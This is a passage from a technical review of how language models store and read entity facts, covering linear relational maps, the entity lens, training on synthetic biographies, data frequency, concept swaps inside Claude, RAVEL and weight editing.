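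| Question | Right answers, original map | Right answers, matrix from the paired question | Right answers, offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| country's capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| country's largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| athlete's position (24) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| athlete's sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The map still gave 12 capitals with the largest-city matrix and the capital offset. The matrix seems to supply the information specific to the country, while the offset steers the result towards one kind of answer. The matrices are not fully interchangeable, since one fitted on the currency question gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The test covers just two pairs of relations because it needs relations with shared subjects and working maps. Fathers and mothers would have been a harder test, but their maps almost never give the right answer.

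If two relations can share a matrix, the second needs only its own offset, not the whole new reader described in the background section. In GPT-J, that is 4,096 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. So 47 working maps are not evidence of 47 independent readers. It would be fairer to count properties, but neither group of researchers does. There is still fan-out, since a person's vector supplies a sport, a language and an occupation, but the vector supplies fewer separate properties than there are questions. The maps are also the researchers' summaries of a long computation, in which the model may use many attention heads to read one property, as with Pythia's separate basketball head.

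A linear map that returns a country for any subject will also return one for a place that does not exist. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tested for this effect with 15 relations and 200 invented subjects for each. For example, a model asked which country the invented Tedoso Hall is in might answer "United States". In all four models tested, the closer a relation was to linear, the more often the model made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. Wrong answers about real subjects were also more often of the right type for the more linear relations. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, and that some relations have a few very common answers that are easy to guess.

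### Predicting faithfulness without fitting a map

Rohweder and colleagues also asked why a map can be 95% faithful for athletes' sports but 5% for companies' CEOs. They propose that a map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector before anyone has asked a question, rather than because some relations are more linear than others.

To measure prominence, they adapted the Jacobian lens into what they call an entity lens, using the prompt "{} is known for" with the entity's name in the gap. They chose a set of reference entities of the same type, such as other countries, and for each one computed the Jacobian Jᵢ from the vector at the end of the name, halfway through the network, to the model's final vector. For an entity with vector s, the lens is

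lens(s) = average of Jᵢs

Multiplying the result by the unembedding ranks every word in the vocabulary. For each relation, they looked up where the model's own answer came in this ranking, and took

score = −median of log₁₀(rank)

An answer that typically ranks 10th scores −1, and one that typically ranks 1,000th scores −3. The lens has no information about the relation, the list of possible answers or any subject–answer pair.

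A second version of the lens subtracts each reference's vector from the entity's vector and averages Jᵢ(s − sᵢ). This removes what the entities have in common. For Russia, it should suppress "Europe" and leave words like "vodka" and "Kremlin". It can also remove the answer when the references share it. For 61 French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the eight references were people who were not French, and 665 when all eight were French. In the plain version, the ranks were 64 and 55, respectively.

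Using the version with differences, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the score and faithfulness across 28 relations. (It would be 1 if both put the relations in the same order and about 0 if they were unrelated.) The plain version gave 0.77. In the table, I have turned their scores back into typical ranks:

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Typical rank of the answer in the lens | Faithfulness of the map |
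|---|---|---|---|
| city's country | 1.3 | 3 | 89% |
| country's capital | 1.0 | 7 | 87.5% |
| athlete's sport | 64 | 17 | 95% |
| landmark's continent | 189 | 270 | 92% |
| person's father | 1.0 | 5,100 | 7.5% |
| person's university | 1.3 | 24,000 | 59% |
| company's CEO | 1.0 | 32,000 | 5% |

Several other explanations did not account for the correlation. Controlling for the number of subjects per answer raised it slightly, to 0.76, and so did controlling for how common the answer's first token is. Controlling for both gave 0.78. Eleven of the relations are about people, but the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out.

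They also checked prominence without a lens, by having the model write freely after prompts such as "{} is best known for" and counting how often the correct answer appeared. The right country appeared for 96% of cities and the right father for 11% of people. Over 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the correct answer in its top five. But a country's capital appeared only 29% of the time, even though the map for capitals is one of the best, so what a model writes freely is at most a rough guide to what a map can read.

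### What the entity lens explains

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that linear decodability is largely a property of the subject's representation and not of the relation, but this needs qualifying. Although the lens does not use the relation, the score does, because it is based on the rank of one relation's answers. Results also vary widely for the same kind of subject, with maps reading people's sports well and their fathers badly. So the finding is that some attributes are more prominent than others in a person's vector, and linear maps can read the prominent ones.

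The correlation also leaves open why the map for CEOs fails. The company's vector may barely contain the CEO's name, may not contain it yet at that layer, or may contain it in a form that the model reads nonlinearly, as Hernandez and colleagues proposed. The entity lens would give a poor score in all three cases, because it is also a linear reading, built from the model's derivatives. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the lens and the map failing for the same reason. Rohweder and colleagues note that their result is correlational and does not show that the map uses what the lens reads.

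The lens predicts less well in the other six models they tested, with correlations from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B the ordinary logit lens did better, at 0.79 against 0.66. Even that 0.66 required adding an empty line before the prompt, since the original prompt gave only 0.34. They added the line because the vectors at the first position of a text were unusually large. That is a sensible reason, but they looked for it after seeing the low result.

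### Relations with very few or very many possible answers

The largest departures from the trend come from the number of possible answers. A landmark's continent ranks only about 270th in the lens, yet the map is 92% faithful. With an average of 189 landmarks per answer, the map only has to choose among a handful of continents, so a weak signal is enough. The gender of a first name is similar, since few people are known for it but there are only two possible answers.

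Fathers, mothers and CEOs are at the other extreme, with hundreds of possible answers and a different one for almost every subject. The lens score alone predicts that the map for fathers should be about 46% faithful, but it reaches 7.5%. Across the 28 relations, maps tended to be more faithful than predicted when many subjects shared an answer and less faithful when few did (a correlation of 0.60). Popovič and Färber's relation probes showed a similar pattern.

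A linear map can work even when each answer belongs to only one subject, as it does for the capitals of countries. The capital typically ranks seventh among the words in the lens for its country. A map seems to need an answer that either ranks high in the lens or comes from a short list of possible answers, and the parents of public figures meet neither condition.

### Faults in the test data

Some of the variation comes from scoring only the first token of an answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the model's first token was "University", so a map that always produced this word would score 59%. First-token scoring also can't distinguish between parents who share a first name. Of the distinct mothers in the dataset, 61% have the same first token as another mother, and 58% of the distinct fathers have the same first token as another father.

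A name can also lead the model to the wrong entity. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top word in his entity lens was a fragment of "whistleblower". Rohweder and colleagues trace this to the law firm Thommessen, which is known for its whistleblowing service. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced words about machining, since CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. In these cases the last part of the name seems to have determined which entity the vector describes, much as Madrid and Atlético de Madrid shared an entity cell in Qwen2.5-7B.

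When this happens, a map can fail because it is reading the wrong person, so a low score is weak evidence about whether the relation is linear. This is probably also part of the reason the entity lens is much worse at predicting individual facts than whole relations. Within a single relation, the correlation between how highly the lens and the map ranked the answer ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24, and was lowest for universities and occupations.

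### Differences between models, layers and wordings

Linearity can depend a lot on the model. Besides tense, Valer and colleagues trained sentence probes for language, truth and subjectivity (whether a sentence states an opinion). A probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B predicted that model's answers about a sentence's language with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma's own answers about the language were also much less accurate. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues likewise found that RoBERTa and ModernBERT generally encode relations more linearly than the older GloVe vectors.

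On the subjectivity task, Llama did no better than always giving the most common label, but the probe predicted Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, so a probe could match its output using almost no information from the sentence. Valer and colleagues therefore measure how much a model's answers vary before interpreting a probe's good fit.

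In Llama, the probes could read language and tense from early layers, while truth and subjectivity were clearest in the middle layers, which is one reason to be careful with low scores from a single fixed layer. Rephrasing the truth question as valid or invalid, or as yes or no, made little difference in Llama but shifted Gemma's results, especially in the early layers. Asking the language question in Italian or Spanish lowered Gemma's scores by about 12.5 points.

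### Whether two models with the same outputs must share the property

If a relation is linear in some models but not others, its linearity could be an accident of how one network arranges its vectors. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies mathematically whether a relation that is linear in one model must also be linear in any other model that assigns the same probabilities to every next token.

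Let f(x) be a model's final vector after a text x, and g(y) the unembedding vector for a word y. The probability of y depends on the dot product f(x) · g(y). For any invertible matrix M, replacing every f(x) with Mf(x) and every g(y) with (M⁻¹)ᵀg(y) leaves all the dot products unchanged. The new model therefore has the same outputs but different internal vectors.

Suppose the first model is linear for a question q, so that for every subject s

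f(s, q) = Af(s) + a

Multiplying both sides by M shows that the second model also has a linear map, with the matrix MAM⁻¹ and the offset Ma in place of A and a.

Two models with the same outputs can also differ in ways that M does not cover, because a vector may have components that do not affect any dot product and can be distorted in any way without changing the output. Marconato and colleagues prove that once these components are set aside, models with the same outputs differ only by an invertible linear transformation. So if a relation's map relies only on components that affect the output, either all models with the same output probabilities have the linear relation or none do, whatever their weights.

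The theorem does not conflict with the differences that Valer and colleagues measured, because Llama and Gemma have different outputs, and it also assumes that both models use the same vocabulary. The theorem does not explain why a relation should be linear. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers often see regular patterns that the theorem does not guarantee, which suggests that training or architecture makes some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

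The theorem also covers only the final layer, while the maps of Hernandez and colleagues mostly start from the middle of the network. Two models could give identical answers to every question about Miles Davis and still build their vectors for him differently, with one collecting his attributes at "Davis" and the other looking up each attribute when a question requires it.

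## When training produces a shared entity representation

Large models learn about Miles Davis and France from text that mentions them many times, in many kinds of sentence. Training does not always put such facts into the vector at the name. Suppose a biography says that Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, and then that she spent her early years in Princeton. A network can predict "Princeton" from the name, or from the birth date if hardly anyone else in the data shares it. Both methods reproduce the text perfectly, but only the first helps when someone asks where Anya Briar Forger was born.

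### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested which of these happens. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew the first five at random and set the work city to the location of the employer's headquarters. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, written from about 50 templates per attribute. The name appears only in the first sentence, and the others use a pronoun.

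They trained a small transformer from scratch on all the biographies. They then continued its training on questions and answers about half of the people, a step called fine-tuning. Finally, they tested it on questions about the other half, whom it had seen only in the biographies.

When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model learned to predict the attributes in the biographies more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second group. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which come straight after the name in the biographies and which the model got right 33% of the time. It averaged about 5% on the other five attributes, although always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of the work cities right. Neither a model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, nor other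 fine-tuning settings solved the problem.

Varying the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the second group |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the order shuffled for each person | 4.4% |
| Five, worded differently but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
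| Five, worded differently and in different orders | 96.6% |

Training lasted 80,000 steps in every condition, so the model saw each person's facts about 540 times whether they were written in one version or five.

Shuffling probably helps because it makes the earlier facts unreliable as clues. In a fixed order, the employer always follows the birth date, birth city, university and major, which together identify almost everyone. In five shuffled biographies of the same person, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model must predict it from the name alone. A model that links the employer to the name can predict it in every version.

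### Where the model attaches the facts

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation by freezing the trained model and fitting probes to its final layer at the positions just before each attribute. With one biography per person, the employer probe was right about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six attributes at least 99.8% of the time before the text had stated any of them.

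In the conditions in between, the results depended heavily on the layout of the text. With five wordings and the facts in a fixed order, a probe at the first position found the birth city 45% of the time but the employer, which comes fifth, only 5.5%. Using the full name instead of a pronoun in every sentence raised the figure for the employer to 98%, with the order still fixed. In another dataset, the birth date always came before the birth city and the employer before the work city, but the positions of the pairs varied. The second fact of each pair was much easier to read once the first had appeared, so some links between facts remained.

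A second kind of probe used an input containing only a person's name. Its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across the training conditions. This is good evidence that the model can answer when the attributes are available at the name, and that the training text determines whether they are. But Allen-Zhu and Li read the last-layer vector at an end marker just after the name and let the probe adjust the starting embeddings slightly, so they call the encoding "nearly" linear. They also did not test the vectors with swaps.

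Allen-Zhu and Li also found the problem in a model that, like BERT, sees the whole text and fills in missing words instead of reading from left to right. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes. They attribute this to the model tying each missing word to whichever visible word predicts it best. For "Bellevue", the best predictor is the "WA" after it, not the person's name.

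### Learning the format from other people

A model can learn to answer questions about a person from a single biography if its training data includes several varied biographies of enough other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied and shuffled biographies, to the original group, who had one shuffled biography each. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities alone, the model answered 86.8% of the questions about the original group, up from 4.4% without the celebrities. Probing also showed that the model encoded the original group's attributes closer to their names.

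Adding celebrity biographies also raised accuracy, from 10.0% to 76.3%, when the language model Llama wrote all the biographies in more natural text. Adding ordinary books and Wikipedia articles did not have this effect, and celebrity biographies helped less when their format differed from that of the other biographies. The model seems to learn to attach facts to names in one kind of text, and then does the same for other people who appear in similar text.

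Putting questions into the original training data also worked. A model trained on both one biography per person and questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test, since the model first learned the facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Questions made up 80% of the training mixture, far more than in ordinary web text.

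These models are small and trained almost entirely on biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same dataset, argues that it is still a good guide to large models because small models trained on it store and use knowledge similarly. The experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong in a model trained on the web, where most well-known facts appear in many forms.

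### Frequency in real training data

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar condition in models trained on ordinary text. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject appeared with its answer in the training data, such as "France" with "Paris". They compared these counts with the causality scores of linear relational embeddings, which are maps that can be used to edit a subject's vector and change the model's answer. They preferred causality to faithfulness because models early in training often predict the same word every time.

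The two were closely related, with a correlation of 0.82. Causality averaged above 90% once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The researchers also tested checkpoints of the OLMo models, which are copies saved during training. Relations above these thresholds usually had good linear maps even after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the full training. How often the pairs occur together therefore seems to matter more than how far training has progressed.

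A model can recall a fact it has seen only a few times. In OLMo-7B, stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score was 44%. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls the constellations. It may look up each star's constellation separately, or it may read the constellation from the star's vector in a way that is too nonlinear for one matrix.

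This study cannot separate the number of encounters from their variety, because a pair that occurs thousands of times on the web usually occurs in many different sentences. The biography experiments held the number fixed at about 540 co-occurrences of each person's name and facts, yet probe accuracy ranged from near chance to near perfect across conditions. At least in those small models, repeating a single text did not have the same effect as varying it.

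The correlation also describes whole relations and is of little use for single facts. Merullo and colleagues trained a second model to estimate, from the scores of the linear maps, how often a term had occurred in the training data. For answers alone, such as "The Beatles", about 70% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. For pairs of subject and answer, it was barely better than always guessing the average. Its estimates for the same answer could also vary widely with the subject. Using GPT-J's scores, it estimated the count for Princess Diana as 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, but the true count was 27,094.

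In the newer OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with how often the subject and answer occurred in the same document, 0.57 with answer frequency alone, and 0.14 with subject frequency alone. Their entity lens did better, at 0.74. The studies used different scores, relations and ways of counting, so the lower figures do not refute the earlier result, but they make it unlikely that frequency is the whole explanation. Rohweder and colleagues also cite *LMEnt* (Gottesman and colleagues, 2026), which found that co-occurrence helps predict, but does not fully explain, whether a model acquires a fact during training.

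### Two theories of how networks store facts

The theoretical work mentioned in the background section describes what a network could do in each case. In an associative memory, the network stores facts in a weight matrix. Let k₁, k₂ and so on be codes for the questions, and a₁, a₂ and so on the codes for their answers. The matrix is the sum of one term per fact:

W = a₁k₁ᵀ + a₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by the code for question 1 gives

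Wk₁ = (k₁ · k₁)a₁ + (k₂ · k₁)a₂ + …

If each code has length 1 and any two codes are nearly perpendicular, the first dot product is 1 and the others are close to zero, so the result is close to a₁.

Nichani and colleagues apply this idea to one-layer transformers with fixed, random codes for subjects. These models can store facts in the attention weights, the MLP weights or both. A random code for Miles Davis only identifies him, so a probe could not recover from it that he played the trumpet.

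Ravfogel and colleagues let training change the codes. In their construction, a subject's vector is the sum of one component for each relation, and each component is the code of that subject's answer, in its own block of coordinates. They prove that such a vector can hold every fact about its subject if its length is

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

d is the number of entries in the vector, R is the number of relations, and N is the number of subjects, which in this setting is also the number of possible answers. Each of the R relations has one answer code with 6 log₂ N entries, all either +1 or −1. The extra entry holds the number of the relation that the question asks about.

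With 20 relations, 1,000 subjects need vectors of about 1,200 entries, and a million subjects need about 2,400. The length only doubles because slightly longer codes can distinguish many more answers.

A small MLP then selects the right component. Suppose that the question asks for relation number j. For every entry v in block m, the MLP computes a penalty p = 2 × |j − m| and outputs

max(v − p, 0) − max(−v − p, 0)

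In the requested block, p is 0 and the output is v, because an entry of +1 gives 1 − 0 and an entry of −1 gives 0 − 1. In every other block, p is at least 2, so both terms are zero. Adding up the blocks therefore leaves only the code of the requested answer. The MLP does this without storing facts about any subject.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, vectors of 128 entries were enough to memorise everything. With frozen random codes, the models needed 512 entries. The formula gives 1,153, which guarantees success but is far more than training needs. Its prediction about growth was more accurate. With eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, the length needed grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of subjects when training could change the codes, and much faster when the codes were frozen. Linear maps could read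 almost every attribute from the learned codes but none from the frozen ones.

Each training example in these experiments contains only a subject, a relation and an answer. With no birth date or university nearby to predict the answer from, the model has to link every fact to its subject. Allen-Zhu and Li had to vary and shuffle their biographies to make their model do the same. The theory thus describes a good solution for a network that has to link facts to subjects, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary text requires this.

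### Attributes in real models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this structure in five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. They used 42 relations and 4,610 entities, which were people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Hernandez and colleagues' maps predict the model's final vector, but Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes to predict the answer's row in the unembedding matrix directly. They report that Hernandez and colleagues had found no linear encoding for this more demanding target.

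On subjects absent from their training data, the probes ranked the first token of the correct answer above every other token in the vocabulary for 58–66% of facts about people and 33–46% of facts about films, depending on the model. They did worse on the starting embeddings and best in the second half of most networks, which fits the enrichment described earlier. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to using more examples per relation and training the probes to match the target vector's direction but not its length.

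Like any probe result, this does not show that the models use the information. Performance also varies with the relation. On the T-REx benchmark, the probes recovered about 85% of the languages that people speak, but less than 45% of the genres. Some of the failures on the larger dataset may be facts that the models never learned, because the researchers filtered out unknown facts only for T-REx.

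They then trained a one-layer model on sentences about the same facts, with five wordings for each relation. Probes found the right answer for 71% of facts in the starting embeddings, but only 52% after the layer. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell because the layer has to predict the next word from the subject's vector, and that word is often part of the sentence template. When each name was a single token, the figure passed 97%. Real models assemble most names from several tokens, so they cannot simply keep a finished list of attributes in one embedding. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that the two theories are compatible, like the two pictures in the background section, with associative lookups filling the vector that the geometric account describes.

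### Rare entities and facts in one wording

An obscure person may appear in only a few texts, and those are often copies of one another. The biography experiments suggest that more copies would not help much. A model trained on them might complete the person's biography word for word but fail to name their employer when asked, because it learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentence. Changing the vector at the person's name would then not reliably change the employer the model gives.

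Given the celebrity results, a footballer with one short profile may benefit from the similar profiles of thousands of better-known footballers. Someone whose only biography is in an unusual format probably benefits less. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important documents before training, and a small model can do this without knowing the facts. Even translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

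Most experiments on large models leave out facts and entities that the models know poorly. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model already gets right, and Yona and colleagues looked for entity cells using 200 popular entities. Such subjects are the most likely to have appeared often and in varied text in the training data. The evidence for a shared representation is therefore strongest for famous entities, and the success of a linear map on France is a poor guide to how the same model stores facts about a village with a single web page.

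## What happens to other answers when the representation is changed

If many parts of a model read the same vector for France, changing that vector should change several answers at once. Researchers have tried replacing the entity, so that the model treats France as China, and replacing one attribute in the vector, such as the capital. They have also tried editing the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question from then on.

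If answers about an entity are read from a shared vector, replacing the entity should change all of them. Replacing one attribute should change only the answers that depend on it, as long as attributes have separate directions, as the capital and currency do in the first row of the France and Japan example. Editing the weights should work much like replacing an attribute, because the new weights alter the vector each time the model processes the name.

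### Replacing the whole entity

The France swap described in the background section uses the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Let h(t) be the vector at position t in some middle layer, and f(t′) the final-layer vector at position t′. For each layer, the researchers computed

J = average of ∂f(t′) / ∂h(t)

over a thousand passages of ordinary text, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives one row per word in the vocabulary. The row for "France" is the direction in that layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to write "France" at some point. Hernandez and colleagues average the same kind of derivative over eight subjects of one relation. The Jacobian lens averages over unrelated text instead, which removes most of what is specific to a single question.

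To swap France for China, the researchers make the two words' directions the columns of a matrix V. They then compute how much of each direction the vector contains, exchange the two amounts and write the result back:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c* − c)

Here c holds the coordinates for France and China, and c* is the same pair in reverse order. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which accounts for any overlap between the directions. Suppose the directions are perpendicular with length 1, and the vector's coordinates are 3 for France and 0.5 for China. The swap changes them to 0.5 for France and 3 for China. A swap at double strength moves each coordinate twice as far, to −2 for France and 5.5 for China.

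The swap changes the vector only along the France and China directions. If the vector for France stored "euro" in a direction at right angles to these, later layers reading the currency from there would still get "euro". Claude answered "yuan", so its later layers apparently derived the currency from the country direction. This also supports reading the result as evidence of a shared identity rather than a shared list of attributes.

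The direction for "France" might also overlap with the one for "euro", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. The researchers checked for this with questions that depend on an intermediate concept they don't name, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider" for "ant") took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that the direction for "spider" does not simply contain "8".

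The 192 trials summarised in the background section used the same swap at every token position in a band of middle layers, regardless of the question in the prompt. The swap succeeded in 40% of trials, and in 53% at double strength.

Failures occurred mostly when the original item's direction was weak in the vector before the swap. The researchers measured this strength as the cosine similarity between the vector and the direction, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words. The failed trials are weak evidence either way, for the reasons already given for number words.

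The lens also has directions only for single-token words, such as "France" but not "Miles Davis". The researchers describe ways to build directions for longer names, and they expect others can improve these methods. Their test does not show that the model read the country from the last token of its name, because they edited every position at once.

In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers replaced a country's input embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings, using sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country and switched abruptly to the other at some threshold. If later layers treat identity in this all-or-nothing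 way, a swap that is slightly too weak could leave the original answer intact, which may be part of why doubling the strength helped.

### How many components read these directions

The swap tests only four questions per item. To estimate how widely the network uses the word directions, the researchers measured how strongly each MLP layer amplifies them. The middle MLP layers responded about ten times as strongly to a word direction as to a random one. They responded to the output directions of individual neurons about as strongly as to random directions. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to the word directions as to ordinary directions.

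Some attention heads also seem to specialise in moving this content between positions. The researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied word directions most strongly and accurately. In the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

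These measurements show that many components could read a direction such as the one for "France", but not that each component uses it to answer a different question. They therefore support fan-out less directly than the swaps do.

### Whether recall depends on these directions

The researchers nevertheless list one-step factual recall among the tasks a model can perform without these representations, and Anthropic's summary includes "recalling simple facts" among those tasks. This seems to conflict with the France result, because completing "The capital of France is" takes only one step of recall.

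Their main evidence comes from removing the directions. At each position, in a band of middle layers, they found the ten most active word directions and removed the vector's component along each. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. Scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, or on questions whose answer appears in a given passage. But on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer to a trivia question, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

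The evidence that recall survives is mixed. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so a model can choose it without generating it. Trivia questions also often describe a person or place without naming it, so the model has to infer the entity before it can recall anything about it. This makes it hard to tell from the scores how much of the loss comes from failed inference and how much from failed recall.

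A successful swap shows that later layers respond to the direction for "China" when it is strong, while a removal that does no harm shows that they can produce the answer without the direction for "France", perhaps from the rest of the vector. The word directions active at any time typically account for less than 10% of the variance in the model's vectors, so most of the variance remains after their removal. Both results can be true if the model can retrieve a fact in more than one way, as Hochman and colleagues found in Llama and Qwen3.

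A further test suggests that a model can hold the same information in two forms, only one of which the swap changes. The researchers showed Claude passages with lines of roughly equal length and swapped the word directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. In one example, this changed Claude's answer about the line length from 46 to 65, and its answer about the first letter of that number from F to S. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still broke its lines at about the original length. The pattern held across eleven passages. Claude therefore chose where to break lines using a different representation of line length from the one it used to answer the questions.

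If entities work the same way, a swap could change every answer the model gives about France without changing other computations that depend on the country. The experiments with France did not test this.

### Outside assessments

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, treats the 192 trials as evidence that different computations reuse the concept, but not that the concept fully controls the answer. It also reports a partial replication on Gemma 3 4B, an open model. With the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the older logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article did not repeat the swap, so the replication confirms that the lens finds the concept but not that the model uses it.

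Anthropic also published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. A separate project, *JLence*, rebuilt the method from its description for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and checked its derivatives against numerical estimates. Replications on open models matter because nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude's internal vectors.

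*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, concludes that the method finds something significant inside models but warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analysis. The newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises a sharper objection from a critic named Hoel, that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure. The researchers also say this in their paper. However, when they tested unspoken intermediate concepts in three sizes of Claude, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along the logit lens's. The objection therefore applies more to the novelty of the readout than to the swap.

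### Changing one attribute

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, uses the sharper test from the background section, which changes only part of the entity's vector. It covers several kinds of entity, and its attributes for cities include country, continent, language and time zone. The method being tested must find the part of the vector at the name's last token that holds one attribute. The researchers then replace that part with the corresponding part of another entity's vector.

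For example, researchers might copy the "country" part of Tokyo's vector into the vector for Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan", but should still answer that people in Paris speak French.

RAVEL's overall score is the average of a cause score and an isolate score. The cause score is the share of questions about the chosen attribute for which the answer changes as intended. The isolate score is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays the same. Replacing the entire vector would ideally give a cause score of 1 and an isolate score of 0, and changing nothing would give the reverse. Both average 0.5, so a method has to score above 0.5 to show that it has separated the chosen attribute from the others.

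Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the part of the vector that encodes a given attribute in Llama 2 7B. Their own method, which searches for a set of directions that changes one attribute without changing the others, worked best. It outperformed methods that select individual neurons, which suggests that attributes have their own directions, but that these are spread across many neurons. It still did not come close to separating the attributes completely. This may be partly due to the search method and partly due to real overlap between attributes.

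Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) later used the same kind of test to ask whether sparse autoencoders separate a city's country from its continent in GPT-2 small. Features from four openly available autoencoders struggled to match a baseline of individual neurons, and all did much worse than directions trained to separate the two attributes. So even if we can recognise a feature, as with those for known and unknown entities, editing it may not change only one attribute.

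If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, so a person who came to believe that Paris was in Japan would change its continent too. RAVEL treats that change of continent as an unwanted side effect. A vector can pass the test by storing the country and continent independently, but if the model works out the continent from the country, changing the country changes both and lowers the isolate score. The score may therefore be lower for a model that connects a city's attributes than for one that stores them more like a list.

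Another way to change one attribute comes from research on editing weights. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, look for two directions in the vector at the end of an entity's name. Increasing the vector along direction w₁ should favour the new attribute, and decreasing it along w₂ should suppress the old one. With h as the vector, they add

δ = (h · w₂ − h · w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this exchanges the amounts of w₁ and w₂ in the vector. It is the same operation as the swap in the Jacobian lens's coordinates. But Park and colleagues train the two directions on one question, such as who developed Chrome, until the model answers "Apple" instead of "Google".

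The change that earlier methods would make to the vector can be split into a part along w₁ and w₂ and a remainder. The first part had 24% of the squared length, and adding it alone gave the new answer an average probability of 0.67. Adding only the remaining 76% gave it 0.59. An edit can therefore produce the desired answer mostly through directions other than the most efficient ones, so getting the right answer does not show that the edit changed the model's own representation of the attribute. The directions w₁ and w₂ also did not have separate roles, since each one both raised the new answer and lowered the old one.

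### Editing a fact in the weights

Most of the methods that Park and colleagues compare edit the second matrix of an MLP layer. Let k be the activity of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Chrome", and v the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream there. The layer computes

Wk = v

To change a fact, an editor looks for a new output v* that makes the model answer "Apple", and then a change Δ to the weights such that

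(W + Δ)k = v*

For one fact, the simplest solution is

Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ ÷ (k · k)

For any other neuron activity k₂, the edited layer's output then changes by

Δk₂ = (v* − v) × (k₂ · k) ÷ (k · k)

If the activity for another browser has an overlap of 0.3 with the activity for Chrome, as measured by the last fraction, that browser receives 30% of the change intended for Chrome. Practical methods add terms to reduce this unintended change, and usually spread the edit over several layers.

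This formula has a different consequence for questions about Chrome itself. When the name comes before the question, k cannot depend on the question, so the edit adds the same full vector to Chrome's representation whether the user asks about its developer, its release year or the language it is written in. Other answers about Chrome will stay the same only if the parts of the model that produce them do not respond to that vector.

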